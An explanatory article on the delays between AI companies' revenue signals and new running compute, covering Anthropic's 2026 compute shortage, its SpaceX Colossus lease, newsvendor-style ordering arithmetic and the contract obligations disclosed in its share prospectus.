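# Time lags between AI revenue and new computing capacity

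## The steps between AI revenue and running chips

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips, which they house by the tens of thousands in data centers. Some of these data centers draw as much electricity as a city. The chips, data centers and electricity are together called compute. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and their rivals sell access to their models and spend heavily on more compute. A new customer can start paying within minutes, but AI companies order compute one to three years ahead because making the chips, constructing the building and connecting the power take far longer.

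Lead time is the time between ordering something and being able to use it. The total delay starts earlier, with the sales figure that led a company to order, and ends when the new compute runs. The pipeline is compute on order or under construction. Online capacity is compute that is installed, powered and usable.

AI companies mostly quote annualized revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion of sales in March becomes $12 billion. When sales grow quickly, this figure is much higher than what the company has taken in. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $47 billion by May 2026. Anthropic's actual revenue for the first half of that year was $16.28 billion, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on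 the hook for billions in compute* (Herrera and Kahn, 2026).

Forecasters of AI progress have their own reason to care about the delay. A takeoff model is a quantitative model of how fast AI capability grows once AI speeds up its own development, and compute is one of its main inputs, beside labor and data. Developers need compute to train each larger model, to run experiments, and to run the AI systems that take over research work. In the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson built for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2023, capability depends on the effective compute in the largest training run:

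effective compute = software efficiency × computation per dollar × dollars spent

The three terms multiply, so their growth rates add, and doubling spending has the same effect as doubling software efficiency. But the money has to be turned into running chips first. *GATE* (2025), a later model from Epoch AI, treats spending as part of a loop in which investment adds to the stock of effective compute, AI automates more work, the economy grows, and that growth pays for more investment. Any delay between the investment and the running chips slows the loop.

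How much these lags matter depends on how far AI can advance through software alone. In most simulations with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), software contributes the larger part of the progress toward human-level AI, and that part doesn't require new infrastructure. In some simulations, though, self-improvement stalls until more compute arrives, and better automated coding helps less and less as the project runs short of compute for experiments. The opening date of the next data center matters a good deal in those cases.

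### From a sales figure to a working chip

The usual order of events is this:

1. A revenue signal appears, meaning any observed sales figure that changes what a company or its lenders expect future revenue to be. Companies read other evidence alongside it: OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists user growth, enterprise commitments and the utilization of existing capacity.
2. The company revises its forecast of the compute it will need, and be able to pay for, in each coming year.
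3. It signs a commitment, a contractual duty to pay for future compute. The other party is often a cloud provider, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Anthropic's own customers, by contrast, can mostly cut their usage at little or no notice.
4. Chip makers produce the chips. Meanwhile a developer clears the land and puts up the buildings, and a utility or an on-site power plant prepares the electricity supply.
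5. The site powers on.
6. Crews install the racks (cabinets that each hold dozens of chips), connect the cooling and the network, and test the result.
7. The company puts the chips to their first use, in training or in answering customers.

Chip production, building work and the power connection run side by side. Workers in a chip factory can get on with an order whether or not anyone has poured concrete in Texas. The chips cannot run until all three are done, however, so the slowest of them sets the date:

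total delay = time to decide and sign + the longest of (chips, building, power) + installation

A hypothetical company finds in January 2026 that its annualized revenue is twice what it expected. It revises its forecast over the spring and in June signs a contract for 500 megawatts at a new site. The chips then take 12 months, the building 14 and the grid connection 24. These steps run at the same time, so the site has everything it needs in June 2028, when the electricity arrives. Installation takes three more months, and the first training run starts in September 2028, 32 months after the company saw the higher revenue. If each step had started only after the previous one finished, the process would have taken 58 months.

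Paying the chip maker to deliver six months sooner would not get this company's chips running any earlier. If the company instead brought in gas turbines, it would have power after 10 months rather than 24. Power would arrive 14 months sooner, but the chips would start work only 10 months sooner, in November 2027, because the building would then be the slowest item.

Epoch AI uses similar logic when it estimates start dates for real sites from satellite images and permits. Its researchers assume that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, they move the estimate later until they see evidence of it.

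Real projects are more complicated than the formula. Large sites open in stages, so one order produces a range of delays. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that Microsoft's Fairwater site would start its first phase in March 2026 and reach full operation in September 2027. The slowest path, the wait for power, can also begin before an AI company has any revenue signal to respond to, because some developers already hold land with permits and a large power connection when the company comes looking.

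Anthropic's expansion is an example of this sequence. In November 2025, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, the company announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. According to Epoch AI's reconstruction, investors then committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, while separate loans of about $15.2 billion funded the construction of five data center sites with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The chips and buildings had different owners and lenders, and work on both proceeded in parallel. The racks arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, and lenders expected to have paid out around $24 billion for them by summer 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew more than fivefold within about six months of the announcement, but in August 2026 installation of the racks had only begun.

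### How much compute, and whose

Computing capacity is commonly measured in gigawatts, the power that a site or a fleet of chips can draw, or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of calculation. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, so capacity grows faster in H100-equivalents than in gigawatts. OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a factor of 9.5, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the growth in H100-equivalents at roughly 17 times.

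The stock of compute and annual additions to it are easy to confuse, partly because they are now about the same size. The world's stock in January 2026 was over 15 million H100-equivalents, which need more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The estimate is based on chip sales, so some of those chips were probably not yet installed. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive said that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts that year and that the figure roughly tripled annually. If additions tripled every year, two thirds of the stock at the end of any year would be less than a year old, and most running compute would come from orders placed in one fairly short period.

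Arnold (2026), an analyst at the research firm BloombergNEF, counted over 23 gigawatts of data center capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, including data centers not built for AI. Announcements often leave unclear how much of a site will be running by a given date. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computing equipment in November 2026. Several sites are planned to draw substantially more power than they can today.

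Each company's compute changes at a different rate from the world total. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's median estimate, or about 12% of the world stock. The five leading developers together used about 6.1 million, or roughly 40%. Ownership was distributed differently, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI.

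A single company can get around the delay by renting chips that are already running. SpaceX, for example, built large data centers for its own models and now rents part of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. The renter's wait may be only as long as it takes to sign a contract and move in. Renting adds nothing to the world's total compute, though, and someone else had to order those chips long in advance. A lag measured at one company can therefore be much shorter than the lag for the industry.

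### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that a typical AI data center costs $44 billion in capital per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes to computing hardware and $14 billion to everything else, including the building, electrical and cooling equipment, labor and land. Other estimates can differ simply because they measure power differently. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, as it stood in December 2026, gives $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, split $26 billion to $12 billion. IT power is about 1.14 times the power of the AI servers alone, so this equals a little over $43 billion per gigawatt of server power, close to the earlier estimate. The cost is nearer $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, fits that reasonably well, at $32 billion for a planned 1.2 gigawatts,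 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Somebody has to raise those sums before or during construction. For an AI company that rents its compute, the relevant figure is the yearly cost. Amodei roughly estimated this at $10 to 15 billion per gigawatt, doing the arithmetic in his head during the interview.

Epoch AI estimates a lower cost for a large cloud company that owns its site, about $8.5 billion a year for one gigawatt of IT power. The estimate spreads each purchase over the working life of the equipment and adds a return on the money tied up in it. Together these come to 24% of the purchase price per year for servers and networks and 13% for buildings. Applied to the $26 billion and $12 billion above, those rates give about $7.8 billion. Electricity adds only about $0.6 billion. The result depends heavily on how long the chips stay useful. If the computing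 equipment lasts three years, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion, and if it lasts seven, the cost falls to $7 billion. Amodei's range is therefore plausible for a renter who also pays the owner's profit, or for anyone who expects chips to age fast. OpenAI's spending also falls within that range, by a crude calculation. Its compute budget for 2025 was around $17 billion, and its fleet that year averaged something like 1.25 gigawatts, which makes about $13 billion per gigawatt.

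Arnold expects the 14 largest listed data center operators to spend close to $750 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion the year before. Spending on computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US economic output in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### Expected revenue and running compute

If companies order compute one to three years before they can use it, the compute running this year reflects the revenue they and their lenders expected one to three years ago. By the same reasoning, revenue in 2026 will mainly affect compute in 2027 to 2029.

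People who place the orders describe similar timing. Amodei said that it takes "a year or two" to build or reserve data centers, and that a company decides how much compute to get before it knows the demand. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), written for a general audience by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes commitments "made years in advance". Both have an interest in explaining large commitments to investors, but the figures support their account. At Amodei's prices, the 1.9 gigawatts that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 cost $19 billion or more a year. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion at the end of 2023 and $6 billion at the end of 2024, too little to justify orders on that scale from existing sales.

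Friar also argues that compute affects revenue. OpenAI's compute and annualized revenue both roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025, and she argues that more compute in those years would have brought in more revenue, sooner. That is compatible with a long delay between expected revenue and compute. But the length of the delay can't be inferred from the two growth curves, because a curve that triples every year keeps the same shape when it is shifted in time. Friar adds that OpenAI commits capital in tranches as demand appears. To the extent that it does, part of each year's compute reflects more recent information than the original plan.

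The delay is visible when growth changes pace. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion to more than $47 billion in the first five months of 2026, but an order signed in response could not have produced a new gigawatt site by that summer. Any compute Anthropic added that quickly had to come from orders it had already placed or from capacity other companies had built for their own reasons.

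## Ordering compute before revenue is known

An AI company has to order compute before it knows how much revenue it will have to pay for it. If it orders too little, it has to turn customers away or slow its own research, and if it orders too much, it may not be able to pay what it owes. Amodei worked through this choice with round numbers in his February 2026 interview, and events in the following months tested his reasoning fairly severely.

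### Amodei's arithmetic

Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. At that pace, it would pass through $100 billion by December 2026 and reach $1 trillion a year later. To be ready, a company that trusted the trend would have to sign in 2026 for $1 trillion of compute a year, starting in late 2027. Amodei told Patel that he assumed a five-year contract, for a total of $5 trillion.

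If revenue instead grows fivefold a year, it reaches $50 billion at the end of 2026 and $250 billion at the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly bill. Amodei gave the growth rates, and the $250 billion follows from them. If the tenfold growth comes a year late, revenue at the end of 2027 is only $100 billion.

Much of the damage comes from the lead time, because an error in the growth rate compounds for as long as the buyer has to wait:

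expected revenue ÷ actual revenue = (expected growth factor ÷ actual growth factor)^years

A company that expects tenfold annual growth and gets fivefold is wrong by a factor of two after one year, four after two years and eight after three. The difference looks small in monthly terms, at about 21% growth against 14%. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, has made the same point about small monthly differences, according to a summary in BestHub's *How AI Companies Spending Billions Solve*.

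Bankruptcy is likely enough, because the company would survive only if someone lent it several hundred billion dollars just after it had missed its forecast by a factor of four or more. If revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would catch up with the $1 trillion bill after about ten months. By then the company would have paid roughly $400 billion more for compute than it had taken in, before salaries or any other cost. If tenfold growth came a year late, the gap would be about $600 billion. For comparison, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the company's share prospectus. Amodei also said that even revenue of $800 billion would ruin a company with a $1 trillion bill, which is true only if growth has nearly stopped. At fivefold growth, revenue would rise from $800 billion to $1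 trillion in less than two months.

Amodei concluded that Anthropic should order enough compute for revenue in the hundreds of billions and accept the risk of having more customers than it could serve. He said the company had bought enough for quite strong growth, but not for another two years of tenfold growth. In *Anthropic to Outpace OpenAI in Server Efficiency, Internal Projections Show*, Muppidi reported earlier plans that fit this description. OpenAI projected spending about $235 billion on training and running its models through 2028, while Anthropic planned to spend less than a third of that even in its optimistic forecast. Anthropic has since committed to spending several hundred billion dollars.

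### Patel's objection

Patel found this caution hard to reconcile with Amodei's views on the technology. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", a large population of AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability, probably within one to three years. Employers worldwide pay roughly $50 trillion a year in wages. Patel argued that $5 trillion for the compute to run such systems would be a bargain by comparison, and that even on the slowest of Amodei's timelines a buyer should want $10 trillion worth by 2029. He added that slow adoption by big companies would be a weak reason to buy less, because the AI systems could start their own companies or the developer could use them for AI research.

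Amodei replied that he was confident about when the technology would arrive but much less confident about when it would bring in revenue. He thought trillions in revenue might follow within one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long. Developers can easily set up Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, yet large enterprises adopt it many months after start-ups do, because their lawyers and security staff have to approve it and someone has to provide it to thousands of employees. New medicines would take longer still. Even after a COVID vaccine had been developed, manufacturers and governments needed about a year and a half to get it to everyone. If a company orders computing capacity for mid-2027 but its "country of geniuses" doesn't arrive until mid-2028, it will go bankrupt before then.

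He also said that nobody could produce $10 trillion worth of compute by mid-2027, and that the industry as a whole was already on the path Patel described. If yearly additions keep tripling, they will reach about 300 gigawatts in 2029, which at his prices would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Patel pointed out that he had asked about Anthropic, not the whole industry.

Amodei's reply about customers seems right. Data center rent is due every month, and a cure for cancer that brings in no revenue for two years doesn't help pay it. The reply is weaker against Patel's other suggestion, that the developer use the AI systems for its own research, because that doesn't require outside customers to adopt anything. Amodei responded to this suggestion by raising diminishing returns, asking whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion would. Patel said it would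 if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain but repeated that the buyer might go bankrupt first.

Later in the interview, Amodei argued that research results grow roughly with the logarithm of compute, so each extra dollar spent on compute adds less than the one before. For example, raising the share of compute used for training from 50% to 70% allows a model only 1.4 times as large. People who expect AI to speed up its own development may doubt that this pattern would last, because compute would then run AI researchers as well as training runs. But even a company with very productive research has to raise money through sales or loans before its bills are due. The disagreement is therefore about how quickly a large research advantage brings in money. Amodei expected trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030, while Patel thought Amodei's caution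 would suit someone who expected that to take ten years.

### A rule for uncertain demand

Operations researchers have a standard rule for choices of this kind, called the newsvendor rule after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let Q be the amount of compute ordered and D the demand for it, which the buyer doesn't yet know. Cu is the cost of having one unit too few, mainly lost profit, and Co is the cost of having one unit too many.

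Consider whether to add one more unit to the order. If demand turns out higher than Q, the extra unit saves Cu. If demand turns out at Q or below, the unit wastes Co. The buyer should keep adding units until the expected saving equals the expected waste:

Cu × P(D > Q) = Co × P(D ≤ Q)

Rearranged, this gives

P(D ≤ Q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

The buyer's best order is a quantile of the demand forecast, set by the relative costs of shortage and surplus. If a shortage costs as much as a surplus of the same size, the buyer orders for the median forecast. If it costs three times as much, the buyer orders for the 75th percentile and will have enough compute in three cases out of four.

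About two months before the Patel interview, Amodei told the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that Anthropic wanted to be confident it could pay for its compute "even in the 10th percentile" scenario, as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk*. This could be read as describing an order sized for the 10th percentile of demand. In that case, 0.1 = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co), so a surplus unit of compute (Co) would cost Anthropic nine times as much as a missing one (Cu).

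That ratio is hard to reconcile with the profit margins Amodei described to Patel. In his illustrative figures, each dollar of compute that serves customers brings in three dollars of revenue. Each dollar of compute the company lacks therefore loses it $2 of profit, and each surplus dollar wastes at most $1. The rule then gives 2 ÷ 3, an order at about the 67th percentile. To justify the 10th percentile, each surplus dollar of compute would have to cost $18, which is conceivable only if the surplus helps bankrupt the company. The cost per surplus dollar does rise as the surplus grows, which a single fixed value of Co doesn't capture. Researchers can put the first few idle chips to good use, but a surplus so large that the company can't pay its bills may cost the owners their entire investment.

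Amodei was talking about whether Anthropic could pay, so a closer formal version of his words would be to choose the most profitable order that keeps the chance of being unable to pay below 10%. This can permit a much larger order than ordering for the 10th percentile of forecast revenue. According to TeamDay's *Dario Amodei on AI's 'Cone of Uncertainty' Problem*, a summary of the Sorkin interview, he expected between $20 billion and $50 billion of revenue the following year. Suppose $20 billion was the 10th percentile. In Amodei's illustrative figures, a company with that revenue needs about $13 billion of compute, including research. If it had no other costs, it could pay for $20 billion of compute, which would be the right amount for revenue of $30 billion. Cash reserves would allow even more. A company can thus meet Amodei's test while ordering for revenue near the middle of its forecast,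 so the nine-to-one ratio probably exaggerates Anthropic's caution.

Other buyers face different costs. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, listed planned capital spending for 2026 of $200 billion at Amazon, up to $185 billion at Alphabet and as much as $135 billion at Meta. These companies have large profits from older businesses, so a surplus that would ruin Anthropic would hurt their results for a year. Amazon and Alphabet can also rent spare chips to their cloud customers. Their Co is therefore lower, and they should order more than Anthropic would on the same forecast. Competition also raises Cu, and therefore orders, because a customer one company turns away may sign with a rival and stay.

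### Research compute as the buffer

An AI company can use surplus compute for training and research, whereas a newspaper seller has no use for yesterday's papers. Amodei explained this with a toy model in which a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half of it to serve customers and half for training and research. The $50 billion of compute for customers supports $150 billion of revenue, which leaves a profit of $50 billion after the full $100 billion compute bill.

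The company chose the total long in advance. How it divides that total depends on the demand that turns up. If demand is half of what the company expected, revenue is $75 billion and serving it takes $25 billion of compute. Research now has $75 billion of compute instead of $50 billion. The bill is still $100 billion, so the company loses $25 billion. The same arithmetic gives the other cases, in billions of dollars a year:

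| Demand compared with plan | Revenue | Compute for customers | Compute for research | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 75 | 25 | 75 | −25 |
| Two thirds | 100 | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| As planned | 150 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| One and a half times | 225 | 75 | 25 | 125 |
| Double | 300 | 100 | 0 | 200 |

Each billion dollars of compute that a company moves from research to serving customers adds $3 billion of revenue, if there is demand for it. Amodei therefore thinks that profits and losses in this industry depend heavily on forecasting errors. A company that underestimates demand makes a large profit but is short of compute for research, while one that overestimates demand loses money and has more research compute than it planned.

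For forecasts of AI progress, this means that weak sales can speed up research for a while, as long as the company can still pay for the compute it ordered. Weak sales also reduce the next order, but this slows research only after the lead time has passed.

The bottom row of the table is unrealistic, since a company that stopped all research would soon have an outdated model and no customers. Rao has said that Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, according to BestHub. If the company in the toy model reserved $30 billion, customers could get at most $70 billion of compute, and revenue would stop at $210 billion. If demand exceeded that, the company would have to ration its service, charge more or find chips elsewhere.

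### Anthropic's shortage in 2026

Anthropic soon reached roughly that position. Its annualized revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April 6 and more than $47 billion in May, according to a list of the company's announcements by the programmer Willison (2026). Tenfold annual growth, which Amodei had called too risky to plan for, would have raised it to only about $23 billion in five months.

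No leading developer adds compute nearly that fast. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's compute triples each year, which is growth of about 60% in five months, while Anthropic's revenue more than quintupled in five months. If Anthropic's compute had grown at OpenAI's rate, its revenue per chip would have had to more than triple.

At a developer conference in May, Amodei said that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annual rate in the first quarter, and that this was why Anthropic had had "difficulties with compute". That rate amounts to a tripling in three months, which fits the rise from $9 billion to about $30 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* has a fuller quotation, in which Anthropic had planned for a range from hardly any growth up to tenfold.

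If tenfold growth was the top of the range, the forecast was too low as well as the order, and a bolder company with the same forecast would have run short even if it had ordered for the most optimistic case. Amodei's range of $20 billion to $50 billion also seems to have been too low. It seems to refer to annualized revenue, because Anthropic's actual revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, and if so, the company had nearly reached the top of its year-end range by May. One year of shortage is weak evidence against a cautious rule, because a company that always ordered for the 10th percentile of its forecast would expect to run short in nine years out of ten.

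Anthropic's second-quarter accounts resemble the lower rows of the table. The company took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while compute costs were four times as high. The company made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters that Parekh reviewed. So Anthropic had underestimated demand and made money, as expected from the toy model. The profit was much smaller than the $6 billion difference between revenue and compute costs because roughly $5 billion went on staff and other expenses that the model leaves out.

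It is less clear whether research suffered. Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for each dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The drop could have come from moving chips from research to customers, from higher-priced usage, or from software that serves more requests per chip, and the totals don't separate these causes. Herrera and Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 research used $9.7 billion of compute and infrastructure and customers used $2.4 billion. If these figures are right, research still had 80% of the total. But they add up to $12.1 billion, more than twice the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the second quarter. The 80% is doubtful because it would mean that Anthropic's compute costs fell between the first and second quarters, during a shortage.

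Moving chips between uses is the quickest way to ease a shortage, if the software allows it. Anthropic runs its models on Google's and Amazon's own chips as well as on chips from Nvidia and AMD, and a program written for one type doesn't automatically run well on another. Forlini reported that the company spent years building software that assigns work across the different chips. Anthropic can switch the same compute between developing models, helping its own staff and serving customers, according to *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with Rao.

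Usage limits and price increases can also take effect within days, without new chips. Limiting each customer's use spreads the available compute more widely but gives up sales. Raising prices brings in more revenue per chip and discourages the least valuable uses, but may send customers to a competitor. Both also make revenue a less reliable measure of demand, because sales during a shortage reflect what the company could supply, and demand may be much higher.

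Anthropic also offers enterprise customers lower rates if they commit to a minimum amount of spending over several years, Herrera and Kahn found. These contracts don't relieve an existing shortage, but they narrow the range of outcomes the company has to consider when it next orders compute. So far they cover little. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it had taken in during the previous three months.

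### The SpaceX lease

Anthropic made its largest quick addition of compute by renting a competitor's data center. On May 6, 2026, it announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX site in Memphis with more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the two companies' public filings on the deal. Techopedia quoted Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, as writing that the company would start serving customers from Colossus within days. Bringing a new site into service takes a year or more.

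The chips were available because SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1, which it had built for its own Grok models, with its other data centers. It ran into communication delays and mismatched chips (Constantin 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, citing Bloomberg). Anthropic could hardly have planned on these problems when it placed its orders in earlier years.

By June the lease covered about 325,000 chips at two sites. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee for the first two months, for a total of nearly $45 billion. Three months at the full rate cost $3.75 billion, equal to two thirds of what Anthropic spent on all its compute in the second quarter.

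The rent is about $46,000 per chip per year, or a little over $5 an hour. If all the chips draw as much power as those in Colossus 1, the lease covers about 0.44 gigawatts and costs $34 billion a year per gigawatt, more than twice the top of Amodei's range of $10 billion to $15 billion. The newer chips at the second site probably draw more power each, which would lower the cost per gigawatt somewhat. Even so, Anthropic seems to have paid a large premium for chips it could use immediately.

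The lease also allowed either company to leave with 90 days' notice after the first three months. The ordering rule gives a rough idea of what this exit clause is worth to a buyer. Take a buyer who earns $3 for each dollar of compute at the normal price and would otherwise have to commit for a year. As before, the rule puts the order at the 67th percentile of demand. If the buyer can leave after three months, the cost of an unwanted unit falls from $1 to 25 cents, and the order rises to the 89th percentile. If the price then doubles, a missing unit costs $1 of profit and an unwanted one costs 50 cents, which brings the order back to the 67th percentile. On these assumptions, the buyer can pay twice the normal price for compute with the exit clause and still order as much as under a one-year commitment at the normal price. The clause would be worth more if the alternative were a five-year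 commitment.

SpaceX can also end the agreement. In late May its chief executive, Elon Musk, described the agreement as a 180-day lease and wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term. He promised Anthropic a reasonable transition but said SpaceX might need the compute back if supplies became very tight, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that the company could easily find other customers for the capacity because such compute was scarce. The clause therefore protects Anthropic if demand falls, but if demand stays high everywhere, Anthropic could lose the chips on three months' notice and need a year or more to replace them with new ones.

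Anthropic later accepted a longer commitment in return for more compute. By October, it and SpaceX had amended their agreements to run into 2029 and to total at most $120.5 billion. The rent rises to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. Cape Fear Advisors found that neither side can give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest either could leave is the spring of 2027.

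Anthropic may want to leave around then. 金融界's *据悉Anthropic与SpaceX算力合同不延长 月租将上调至31亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reported that the company would not keep the lease beyond the middle of 2027. The information came secondhand from a meeting between Anthropic executives and stock analysts, so it is far from certain. Leaving would make sense, though, if Anthropic rented the chips to cover the wait for capacity it had already ordered. Musk answered that SpaceX would gladly take the compute back but that the opposite might happen, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he said that Anthropic could seek another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026), though he has an obvious interest in saying so. SpaceX had only about 1.7 gigawatts running at the end of September, so it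 would have to build most of that capacity first, and Anthropic would again have to wait for construction.

Anthropic's growth has slowed. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter, according to Parekh. At that rate, revenue would grow a little over fourfold in a year, less than the fivefold growth in Amodei's example of how a company goes bankrupt. A lack of compute may have limited sales, so demand could have grown faster than revenue. Still, a company that had expected the first quarter's 80-fold rate to continue, and signed long contracts to match, would already be in serious trouble.

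## Contracts and debt that fix the orders

A company can revise a forecast without penalty until it signs a contract based on it. Its suppliers then start borrowing against the contract. To get a loan for a data center, a developer has to show lenders a tenant who is committed to paying rent for years. Lenders therefore want contracts that are hard to cancel, and buyers who sign them generally pay less.

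Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. It said this more flexible compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The company gave this spending as a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million, along with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations.

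### Ways out of each contract

In a cloud purchase, a provider such as Google or Amazon runs the chips and the AI company pays to use them. Anthropic's largest cloud purchases are take-or-pay contracts, which require it to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. As of the start of November 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by mid-2033, according to Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

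The Google minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If the two companies settled up annually and Anthropic used only $10 billion worth of capacity, it would still owe Google the other $6.5 billion. Using the rest would cost nothing extra, so Anthropic would probably run the chips anyway, on research if customers didn't need them.

In a chip lease, another company buys the chips and rents them to the AI company, typically for five years. A building lease covers the data center with its power and cooling, but not the chips, and runs for ten years or more. The tenant starts paying when the developer hands over the building.

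Zinner (2026) reviewed the exit terms of Anthropic's cloud contracts in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled*, a Reuters story published by KSL in September, gives the exit terms of its chip leases. Epoch AI describes a building lease at Lake Mariner, one of the sites where Anthropic will house its chips.

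| Contract | Before delivery | After delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud purchase from Google or Amazon | Binding unless the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix it | The same, and Anthropic pays any shortfall below the minimum |
| Cloud purchase from Microsoft | Anthropic can also cancel parts that Microsoft fails to deliver | Binding unless Microsoft seriously breaches the contract |
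| Cloud purchase from SpaceX | Fixed until early 2027 | Either side can then leave on 90 days' notice |
| Chip lease (Broadcom) | Binding on both sides except after a default | The same, with rent due for the full term |
| Building lease (Lake Mariner) | The tenant has signed but pays no rent yet | Rent for ten years |

Under most of these contracts, a buyer that cancels must still pay roughly everything it owes, so cancelling a month after signing saves it little more than cancelling three years later.

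The Microsoft contract is a partial exception. If Microsoft fails to deliver part of Anthropic's order, Anthropic can reconsider whether it wants that part, with more recent revenue figures. This may matter soon, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chip capacity it rents from other companies would arrive later than planned.

Anthropic can also postpone some of its chip rent. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to pay later) in place of rent, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so $1 billion of postponed rent grows to about $1.31 billion after three years at the lower rate.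 Anthropic can therefore run chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but it pays a higher interest rate than lenders charged on most of the chip debt described below.

### What Anthropic owes, and when

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, became public on October 26, and three amendments followed in November. The November 10 amendment put the company's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Nearly all of the remaining $449.3 billion falls due between 2031 and 2045.

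The first year's bill looks manageable. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion in the amended prospectus, slightly more than the Parekh figure given earlier. Four such quarters would bring in $67.8 billion. The company also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion, according to Sean. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise between $56 billion and $63 billion before fees.

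Anthropic's compute bills then get larger. If the $451.6 billion includes the first year, as it seems to, the company owes about $381 billion between October 2027 and the end of 2030, or $117 billion a year. Compute alone would then cost 1.7 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would pass $117 billion within two more quarters. Anthropic has already committed to the payments, though, while that growth is still a forecast.

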